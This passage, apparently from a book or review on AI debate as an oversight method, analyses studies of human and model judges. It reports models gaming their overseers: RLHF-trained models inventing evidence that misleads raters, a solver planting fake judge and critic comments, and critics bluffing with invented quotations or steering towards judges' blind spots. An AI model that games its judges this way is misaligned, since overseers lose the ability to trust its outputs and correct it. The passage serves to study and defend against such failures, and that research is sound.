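The debate should go well if A's model plays Alice and C's plays Bob. Alice says that the analysis leaves out 20 treated patients who died. Bob replies that they died too soon for the drug to have worked. Alice points out that the company counted early deaths in the placebo group, and shows the judge the page. The argument needs only a few claims, so neither debater can hide an obscure flaw in it.

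The effect of B's bad reason depends on whether the debaters can choose their answers. If they can, A's model can agree that the answer is no and win by quoting the page of the report that disproves B's reason. But in most experiments the debaters have to defend opposing answers, so B's opponent would have to argue for yes. It could truthfully refute B by quoting the same page, and B's bad reason for the right answer might then lead the judge to conclude wrongly that the drug works.

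D's opening statement is identical to A's, but in a debate more statements follow. If D's model can't defend the point about the missing deaths, its opponent may expose that weakness. However, a model can understand an argument without having relied on it to reach its answer.

Self-play could also hide the fault. If both debaters are copies of D's model and the user sounds confident about the flawed trial, both may say that the drug works without mentioning the deaths. But either copy could win by pointing out the deaths, so over many debates the rules should reward reading the data whenever the user's tone is misleading, provided that one of the copies tries it.

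Cross-examination in its original form probably wouldn't expose D. The opponent questions a copy of D's model from earlier in the debate, but that copy has seen the same doubtful user. It can cite the missing deaths every time it is asked why it said no, so its answers contain no inconsistency for cross-examination to detect. Barnes and Christiano also point out that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from the reasoning behind its answer, so a mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty.

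To show that the model follows the user's tone, the opponent would need permission to change the question, as a helper in recursive reward modelling could. The judge would have good evidence if a fresh copy said yes to a confident user and no to a doubtful user with a corrected report. Alternatively, Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. They think this would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute in front of a judge.

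Even then, the judge's instructions might not let her use what she learned. If she has to reward the most useful true statement about the trial, she must score D's statement as highly as A's, because it is equally true and useful. She could mark D's statement down only if her instructions also required her to consider how the model would have answered someone else.

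## Whether judges weigh the arguments they read

A judge can reach the right verdict on a debate without weighing the arguments. Suppose she rules that a drug trial is flawed after reading that the company left out 20 treated patients. She may have looked up the page and worked out how the omission changes the death rate. Or she may have sided with the debater who wrote more confidently, or ruled against the company because she distrusts drug companies. Those shortcuts will mislead her when the more confident debater is lying or the company is honest.

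Researchers could measure the rates $s$ and $i$ for judges as well as for models. They would replace a sound argument with a bad one for the same side and check whether the verdict changes, then alter only the tone and check whether the verdict stays the same. The studies in this section provide less direct evidence of whether judges weigh arguments. They cover when judges defer, what judges write in their verdicts and whose minds a debate changes.

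### Answering what one knows and trusting the rest

In the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted an unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot alone and better than they did unaided. That looks like good judgement, but a much simpler habit could produce the same result. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 per cent of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, so that she scores 55 per cent alone. The chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers what she knows and copies the chatbot on everything else, she scores

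$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.82$$

and beats both without weighing a single argument.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the trial's data in *Confirmation bias* and suggest that this habit explains some of the gain on the exam questions. Participants who spent more than one turn talking to the chatbot about a question were significantly less likely to answer it correctly, and a replication found the same pattern. If cross-examining the chatbot had produced the gain, we would expect longer conversations to lead to more correct answers. But people probably also talk longer about questions they find hard, so the pattern isn't conclusive. The habit helps only while people know things that the model doesn't. Once the model is right about everything a person knows, a person with this habit gets the same score as the model.

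Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. They told participants that the model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was usually but not always correct. This encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs.

In one experiment, 192 people talked to a model that was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it did on the questions the model had got wrong. A gain on a quarter of the questions can easily be too small to show in the overall result, but those are the questions where oversight is needed.

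In the other experiment, people read the model's long answers and could check them online, and half also received its advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The time a judge spends on the evidence is therefore a poor measure of whether she has weighed it.

### Debates about programs and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied model judges that could see the whole problem. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A copy of the proposer, the critic, chose whether to agree or disagree and gave its reasons. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged the solution correct or incorrect. The comparison was consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic, so it didn't have to argue for an answer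 it thought false. Many earlier experiments put consultancy at that disadvantage, which made debate look better by comparison.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A program can check the answers to both.

Accuracy would have flattered a lazy judge. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 70 per cent accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which calculates F1 separately for correct and incorrect solutions and takes the average:

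$$\text{macro-F1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F_1^{\text{correct}} + F_1^{\text{incorrect}}\big)$$

The lazy judge gets 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

The table shows how often each model solved the tasks alone, and how many points of macro-F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) the judge gained from debate over consultancy.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Stronger model alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate (95% interval) |
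|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

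In the three pairings where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, wrongly accepted solutions fell from 18.3 to 8.3 per cent of all verdicts. Accepting a wrong solution is more harmful in training than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards bad work rather than just withholding a reward from good work.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In 94 to 99 per cent of cases in those three pairings, judges who saw only the solution and that message reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate. With the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but its score didn't improve. More argument for the proposer didn't provide the same benefit as a critic. In the larger Qwen pairing, a second independent consultant added only 2.1 points,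 which could be chance.

The protocol that worked was closer to a single critique than to the long exchanges that debate theory relies on. Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to verdicts given without training. Debaters trained to win might learn to use later rounds better.

### Checking a claim or repeating it

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims.

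In one programming task, the program had to build a tree of $n$ points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total, $s$. The proposer's program rejected totals below $n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs, ticked off a list of checks and accepted the program. After reading the critic's objection, the judge worked out the minimum for itself and tried three points with a total of 3. It rejected the program for not refusing this input, since the smallest possible total for three points is 5.

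In another task, the program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to that input, which was enough to show that the program was wrong, though the critic misstated what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote in a table that the program handled 0 as a special case. The program had no code to do this, but the judge accepted the program with 99 per cent confidence.

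To measure how common each kind of behaviour was, the researchers had a version of Claude Opus fill in a questionnaire about transcripts. One question was whether the verdict contained the judge's own derivation or only restated what a participant had said. Verification meant any work the judge did itself, such as tracing the code or constructing a counterexample. The next table gives the share of correct verdicts that showed such work.

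| Judge | Consultancy | Solution only | Full debate | Solution and critic's first message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 78% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 67% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 61% | 53% | 25% |

The three judges that gained from debate kept checking when a critic appeared. The other two checked less, as if the critic's opinion made checking unnecessary. The reviewer also marked between 30 and 75 per cent of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections as lucky, depending on the format, because the judge had not done the work needed to justify them.

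Judges who check an answer can still check it against the wrong standard. In 89 to 100 per cent of the cases where judges accepted a wrong puzzle solution, the reviewer found that they had adopted the proposer's rule and tested the solution against that instead of the puzzle. A judge who checked the arithmetic in answer C but accepted the company's choice of patients would make the same mistake.

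The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct solution, usually involved a lot of reasoning. In one case both debaters rightly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them by inventing a bug that a line of the code prevented. The researchers had instructed the judge to distrust the proposer and build its own test. When they removed that advice, Qwen3.5-35B's score in consultancy rose by 8.2 points and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3. But a simpler prompt made gpt-oss-20B worse in every format, partly because its output became harder to parse automatically.

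### How much five pairings can support

The verification rates have several weaknesses as evidence. A single model did the reviewing, and no person checked its work. It reviewed only 51 to 89 correct verdicts for each figure on the programming tasks, so those figures have a margin of error of 10 to 13 points. The drop from 82 to 16 per cent for gpt-oss-20B is too large to be sampling error, but a reviewer consistently biased towards one style of verdict could have exaggerated it. One of the judges that scored close to 100 per cent was itself a Claude Opus model.

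The rates also measure what judges wrote, which may differ from how they decided. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within about three points of the critic's own score. Elasky and colleagues interpret this as judges importing the critic's signal. But a judge that blindly copied the critic would match its score exactly, so only the written checks suggest that judges did more than trust the critic.

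gpt-oss-20B, by contrast, was not simply repeating the critic. The critic's published error rates imply a macro-F1 of about 0.73, and a judge that copied the critic would have scored the same. gpt-oss-20B scored 0.79 after debates, close to its score in consultancy. It may have done some checking in reasoning that the saved transcripts don't contain.

A direct test would give each judge false objections as well as true ones. If a judge checks the objections, false ones should not make it reject correct programs more often than it does with no objection. A judge that trusts the critic would reject many more correct programs after false objections.

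With only five pairings, a measure could also separate the successes from the failures by chance. A random ranking would put the three successful pairings on top one time in ten. With four unrelated measures, at least one would do so about a third of the time, and Elasky and colleagues discuss about that many, including the judge's raw ability and the gap between a model's skill at checking and at solving. Moreover, the three successful pairings had both a superior critic and a judge that checked, while the other two had neither, so the experiment can't show that checking matters in its own right. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis that fits their set of experiments.

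One follow-up supports the condition about the critic. When the researchers replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. It fell because the new judge did much better without debate, which left less for a critic to add, and not because debate had become worse.

The less capable a judge is than the critic, the more she could gain from its help, but the less able she may be to check its claims. This is a problem for overseeing very capable systems. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their plain-language account, Elasky and colleagues report that the least capable judges were the least likely to verify anything and made more mistakes when they tried.

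They had also hoped to include mathematics, but in pilot debates models kept reaching correct final answers through nonsensical steps, even on recently published problems. In one debate that reached the right answer, the critic approved the crucial step without testing it. These answers are like B, and a judge who is asked only about the final number has to accept them.

### People who begin with the wrong belief

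People bring prior beliefs to a debate. Carro and colleagues collected one judgement from each of 507 participants, across ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Participants first said which of two general claims they believed, for example about whether any supersonic aircraft can fly reliably, and then chose between two specific statements, for example about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, which might be defending the false statement, and chose again.

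Among the 92 people who judged the statements they had just seen debated, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among the 80 who used consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. After adjustment for multiple tests, a change as large as the one after debate would occur 2.8 per cent of the time if debate made no difference.

The totals are less informative than the people who changed their minds:

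| Method | Began right | Switched to wrong | Began wrong | Switched to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 38 | 4 (11%) | 54 | 19 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 41 | 18 (44%) | 39 | 16 (41%) |

In consultancy, people who started out right switched answers at almost the same rate as people who started out wrong. If about half of each group met a consultant who disagreed with them, and the people who switched were mostly in that half, then more than four in five of those who met disagreement switched, as we would expect if they trusted the speaker. These judges also became more confident, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, but no more accurate. In debate, people who were wrong were three times as likely to switch as people who were right, so something connected with the truth was affecting them.

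The result is still modest. The debate group happened to start below 50 per cent, which left it more room to rise. It finished with 53 correct answers out of 92, and coin tosses would land at least that far from half, in either direction, about one time in six. The pattern of switching is better evidence, because judges who tossed coins would have abandoned about half of their correct answers, and these judges abandoned 11 per cent. But the pattern doesn't show what persuaded the judges. A debater defending a truth can name real aircraft and real dates, and judges may find such detail convincing without following the argument.

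People's prior beliefs still strongly affected their accuracy. Accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent among people who held the false general belief and from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent among those who held the true one. The first group gained more but still did worse than guessing, and neither change was statistically significant on its own.

Salman Rahman and colleagues studied the same problem in 2025 using claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people are likely to have firmer opinions. They also divided judges by prior belief, into mainstream and sceptical groups. As Carro and colleagues describe the results, debate again beat consultancy, but people gained less from it, as they were more accurate to begin with. Together, the studies suggest that debate can shift people who lean towards the wrong answer, on both familiar and obscure topics. Because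 the studies differ in topic, design and starting accuracy, it is hard to say how much the strength of a belief matters.

### Whether a correction carries over

A judge who has weighed an argument should be able to apply what she learned from it to other questions. Carro and colleagues tested this by having 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about US policy on supersonic flight might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

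Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the earlier question and 58.4 per cent on the new one. A statistical test comparing the 58.4 per cent with chance gave a $p$ of 1.0, so it doesn't support Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit of debate "transfers across related subtopics".

That figure doesn't mean that debate certainly had no effect. The Holm correction, which guards against false alarms when researchers run many tests, raises $p$-values, up to a maximum of 1. The uncorrected $p$-value is about one in seven, which is the chance that guessing would produce a score at least this far from half. That is also weak evidence of an effect. If true accuracy were 58 per cent, researchers would need around 270 people to have a good chance of distinguishing it from guessing.

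Carro and colleagues also point out that people did about equally well whether the final question was the debated one or a related one. But the uncertainty interval for that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the study could have missed a large loss of benefit. The questions before and after the debate also differed, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from the later question being easier.

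Even a clear result would not show what had carried over. The researchers required debaters to keep to a general position on the topic, so people reading a debate about US policy also read that Concorde had flown passengers, and could use that fact to answer the question about the crash. This would be a benefit, but a smaller one than becoming better at judging arguments.

### What debate did to model judges

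The results for model judges were mixed. When they were given no belief beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. These judges often already had the facts, so a debate added little new information but exposed them to a well-written case for a falsehood.

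Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with the true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with the false one. These changes were small and could be chance, but they were larger when the final question was a related one. A judge that weighs arguments should move towards the truth whichever belief it starts with. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so to some extent, and its accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

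However, a belief that a model is instructed to hold is a poor approximation of a person's belief. The models had instructions to answer from a given perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction.

### Errors a debater can look for

So judges make mistakes of different kinds, and some are much more dangerous than others. If a judge errs at random on 5 per cent of claims, a dishonest debater wins 5 per cent of the time whichever claim it defends. An honest debater still does far better, so the incentive to be honest survives. If the judge is always wrong about a particular 5 per cent of claims, her average accuracy is the same, but a debater can steer the argument towards them. With 20 possible claims to choose from, the chance that at least one falls in her blind spot is

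$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win in this way. The outcome then depends on the worst claim a debater can reach, which is hard to predict from a judge's average accuracy. They propose diverse juries as a possible remedy. The following figures show why the diversity is essential, given that each juror misjudges 5 per cent of claims and the majority decides.

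| Judge or jury | Wrong about a claim picked at random | Wrong about at least one of 20 claims a debater can choose from |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5% | 64% |
| Three judges with unrelated blind spots | 0.7% | 14% |
| Seven judges with unrelated blind spots | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Any number of judges with the same blind spot | 5% | 64% |

A jury makes it harder, but not impossible, for a debater to find a false claim that the judges will accept. A debater who could try 1,000 claims would almost certainly find one that deceived two of the three judges, and would have an 18 per cent chance of finding one that deceived a majority of the seven. Training gives a model many attempts to find such claims.

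### Juries of people and of models

Carro and colleagues tried juries of both kinds. They formed 72 human juries, each made up of three participants who had separately judged the same debate. The accuracy of majority verdicts rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent after debate. When they weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the highest of any of their human protocols.

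Majority votes gained 19 points and the same individuals gained 13, but most of the difference comes from the arithmetic of majority voting. If individuals improve from 46 to 59 per cent accuracy and err independently, majorities of three improve from 44 to 63 per cent. The votes also reuse judgements from the other experiments, so they aren't separate evidence that debate works.

After debates, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent overall, though only about a quarter of judgements were that confident. But consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate, so developers who weight votes by confidence would need to check that confidence tracks accuracy for the method they use.

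When people discussed a debate in small groups, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent while their confidence kept rising. Discussion with two language models raised accuracy by less than 3 points, which may be due to chance.

Panels of models show more clearly how judging can go wrong. Carro and colleagues gave two judges on a three-judge panel one general belief and the third the opposite belief. When all three were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, these rates were 53.8 and 5.1 per cent, and accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. The judges were responding to how many others disagreed with them, which was no guide to the truth because the researchers had chosen that number. Increasing the panel from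 three judges to seven made no reliable difference, as one would expect if copies share blind spots.

Mixed panels of seven judges, drawn from five models and each given a different demographic persona, improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent through discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. In the mixed panels, minority judges were more likely to change their answer when they were wrong (27.8 per cent) than when they were right (11.1 per cent). Among the copies, minority judges were more likely to change when they were right (16.5 per cent) than when they were wrong (8.6 per cent).

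This is the best evidence so far that diversity helps judges respond to arguments and not just to numbers. But the mixed panels differed from the others in both models and personas, so it is unclear which made the difference. They were also more accurate before the debate, perhaps because the induced beliefs affected them less. And different companies' models learn from much the same public text, so their blind spots may overlap more than expected.

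None of these juries heard the kind of debater that Voudouris and colleagues have in mind, one trained to find claims that a particular panel gets wrong. The researchers assigned these debaters the statements they defended.

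## What training on these signals does to the model

Training could produce such a debater. A model in training receives thousands of verdicts and moves towards whatever earns approval. Even if the judge rarely makes a certain mistake at first, the model can learn to produce the outputs that cause it.

The formula for RLHF shows how this happens. The best policy under it gives each answer a probability proportional to

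$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward $r$ is the rate at which a judge approves each kind of answer. A lower $\beta$ lets training move the model further from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

| Kind of answer | Judge approves | Starting model | After training, $\beta = 0.2$ | After training, $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 70% | 93% | 14% |
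| Wrong and clumsy | 10% | 27% | 1% | 0% |
| Wrong and persuasive | 100% | 3% | 7% | 86% |

The judge was right about 87 per cent of the starting model's answers. Mild training on her verdicts raised the model's accuracy from 70 to 93 per cent. Stronger training on the same verdicts cut its accuracy to 14 per cent, while the share of answers she approved rose to 99 per cent. This is reward hacking, and testing the judge on the starting model's answers would have given little warning of it.

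### Human raters before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Raters judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question, which had two possible answers. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test inputs.

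The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The table shows how often raters approved wrong outputs and how often they were mistaken overall.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All verdicts mistaken, before → after |
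|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They made at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spending slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

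After RLHF, the question-answering model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence than before, when its inventions were often clumsy. Asked about funding for open-access journals, it defended a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Programs also became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs had become better at passing. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The model's program for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests, but programs written before RLHF often failed the first test a rater wrote.

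The programming result is weaker evidence about human labels than the other two, because the reward came from passing the two simplest official tests rather than from a person's judgement. Wen and colleagues chose this rule after seeing how people checked programs, and it matched human verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched each other. Still, a model trained this way would be expected to write programs that pass simple tests.

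When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models improved, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. So the harm came from the difference between approval and correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself. The models had 7 billion parameters and the raters were rushed, but later experiments found the same pattern with AI judges and much more capable models.

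### Debate training with a frozen judge

One of these later experiments compared debate with training on a judge's unaided verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. They used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and did not update it during training. The judge solved 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly lower but soon overtook it.

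They compared three ways of rewarding the model:

- **Single-player baseline.** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
- **Debate.** Bob, who is the same model with different instructions, writes a short critique of Alice's solution before the judge decides.
- **Answer checker.** A program compares Alice's final answer with the known one, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

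The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. In the baseline and in debate, the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

At its peak, accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6 per cent with the baseline, 74.7 per cent with debate and 77.3 per cent with the answer checker. Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the difference between the baseline and the checker:

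$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

The researchers put the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.87 per cent. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. It also pools only four debate runs and three baseline runs.

They consider accuracy after the peak more important than the two extra points. Accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, but with the baseline it fell as training continued, even though the reward kept rising. This matters most on questions without known answers, where developers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

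To find out whether the judge was still distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepted, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers that it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge who guesses scores about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.52. If it later accepts 69 right solutions and 28 wrong ones, Alice's average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.97, but the MCC falls to 0.14. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily with the baseline but held up for much longer with debate.

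The baseline model learned the crude method of writing comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or Bob. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30 per cent complete, and almost all did by 60 per cent. Meanwhile the judge's own written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one late example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. By lunch she has typed letter 8. The problem asks in how many orders she could type whatever remains. The model answered 128, which is the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters are left. That assumes she always types letter 9 first after lunch. In fact, she may have typed it already, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others. If $k$ of the first seven letters are left, there are $k+2$ possibilities, and the correct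 total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

The model's solution included the comment "Easy win" and imaginary remarks from Bob, who found no flaws. The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted it.

In the debate runs, Alice didn't develop these habits, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob often pointed out steps she had skipped. In one case, Alice found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a cubic equation had three positive roots. Bob objected that at her supposed minimum the equation had only one real root, and the judge rightly ruled against her. But Bob also learned to quibble over wording, for example about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In most runs he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because he received more reward when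 Alice lost.

Two attempts to help the judge without a critic made matters worse. When the judge chose between two solutions, as in ordinary preference labelling, the model learned to hack the judge faster than in the baseline. When Alice had to set out her work in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly. The judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution, so this second attempt didn't test step labelling.

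### A reward for the final answer alone

Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was. The one exception was that the judge should count a solution as incorrect if it relied on advanced results without proving them. They also measured accuracy only by final answers. The experiment therefore shows that debate training kept the model's final answers correct more often, but not whether its solutions became sounder.

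Under the same rule, a judge of the drug trial would have to approve answer B even if a critic showed that the patients didn't know who was getting the drug. That would refute B's reason, but "no" would still be the right answer. If the judge followed the rule perfectly, a critic would gain nothing by exposing bad reasons for right answers.

The rule also makes the judge's job harder. Once the judge finds a flaw in Alice's reasoning, it can no longer rely on her answer and may have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues point out that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that a judge need only check one disputed step.

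Alice, unlike the judge, was told that both her reasoning and her final answer were critical. The judge also found Bob's complaints about skipped steps convincing, so debate may have put some pressure on Alice to justify each step. Testing this would require experts to grade the solutions that reached the right answer, as Uesato's team did for school problems, and compare debate with the baseline and the answer checker.

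### Critics that learn to exploit the judge

Debate's success in this experiment depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe longer texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. The limit also prevents players from fully explaining some real errors, because they take more than 150 words to explain.

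Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment on maths problems by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge, winning with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could already solve. The judge could also already assess most solutions correctly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Kenton and colleagues' own model had more to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

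The difficulty of the problems could affect what a critic learns. If 90 of 100 solutions are right, a critic that reports only real errors can win at most 10 debates, and has to invent objections to win more. If 50 are wrong, it can win up to 50 honestly. But the teams also used different models and rules, so comparing their results can't show which difference mattered most.

A solver can improve while the judge gets worse, because the solver learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. Suppose a judge accepts 80 per cent of right solutions and 30 per cent of wrong ones, and an aggressive critic lowers these rates to 45 and 10 per cent. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but being right still raises the solver's expected reward by 0.35.

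Something like this happened when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and wrote in capitals, and the judge often believed him. Alice's accuracy still held up better than in the baseline, and a rebuttal from Alice helped further, although she too became more aggressive. A rebuttal had not helped in preliminary runs with the stronger judge.

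The critic's bluffing can matter even if a developer releases only the solver, because Alice and Bob are one model with shared parameters. The training that teaches the model to solve problems also teaches it to make false accusations persuasively. Neither accuracy nor MCC measures whether it would do so elsewhere, for example when a user asks it to review someone else's work.

### How much the critic's training adds

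Debate could help because a critic is present or because the critic improves along with the solver. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment tried to separate these effects without changing any model's parameters. For each question they collected 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pairing. They then calculated what would happen if the solver made several attempts and kept the one with the highest score. If $N$ is the number of solutions, and rank $N$ is the one the judge likes best, then with $n$ attempts the solution of rank $k$ is chosen with probability

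$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to produce any of 50 solutions. If the judge picks the one it likes best from ten attempts, the chance that its overall favourite is chosen rises from 2 to 18 per cent, and the chance that one of its top five is chosen rises from 10 to 65 per cent. If those five are persuasive but wrong, this selection lowers accuracy just as training would.

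The main tests covered 28 questions in programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, giving solvers more attempts made them better at winning the judge's approval but less accurate. Adding a critic largely removed this effect. Also choosing the critic's best critiques did not significantly change the solvers' accuracy, which suggests an untrained critic may be enough.

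Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion because a frozen critic did no better than the baseline in their preliminary runs. Both results could be right. Picking the best of ten or twenty attempts applies much less pressure than a full training run, and it gives a solver no chance to learn a trick that works on every question. A fixed critic may handle the solver's existing habits but not new ones that the solver develops in response to it. The two studies' critics also came from different models, and Gould and colleagues say that their method couldn't detect small benefits from better critics.

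An earlier experiment trained debaters but couldn't show whether their own answers improved. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael used questions about long texts and a judge of roughly GPT-4's ability. They trained an open model with about 8 billion parameters to debate, using Direct Preference Optimization on comparisons of more and less successful arguments. It won 82.5 per cent of debates against the version trained only on examples. In consultancy, similar training raised the model's rate of convincing the judge from 36 to 52 per cent.

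Trained debaters used more evidence from the text and the judge became more accurate, so persuasiveness and truth were aligned to some extent in this case. But rebuttals did not yet seem to affect the verdicts. The debaters also had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which teaches a model to make the best case for whichever side it is assigned but does not determine which answer it would give if it could choose.

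### Solutions that a weak checker can follow

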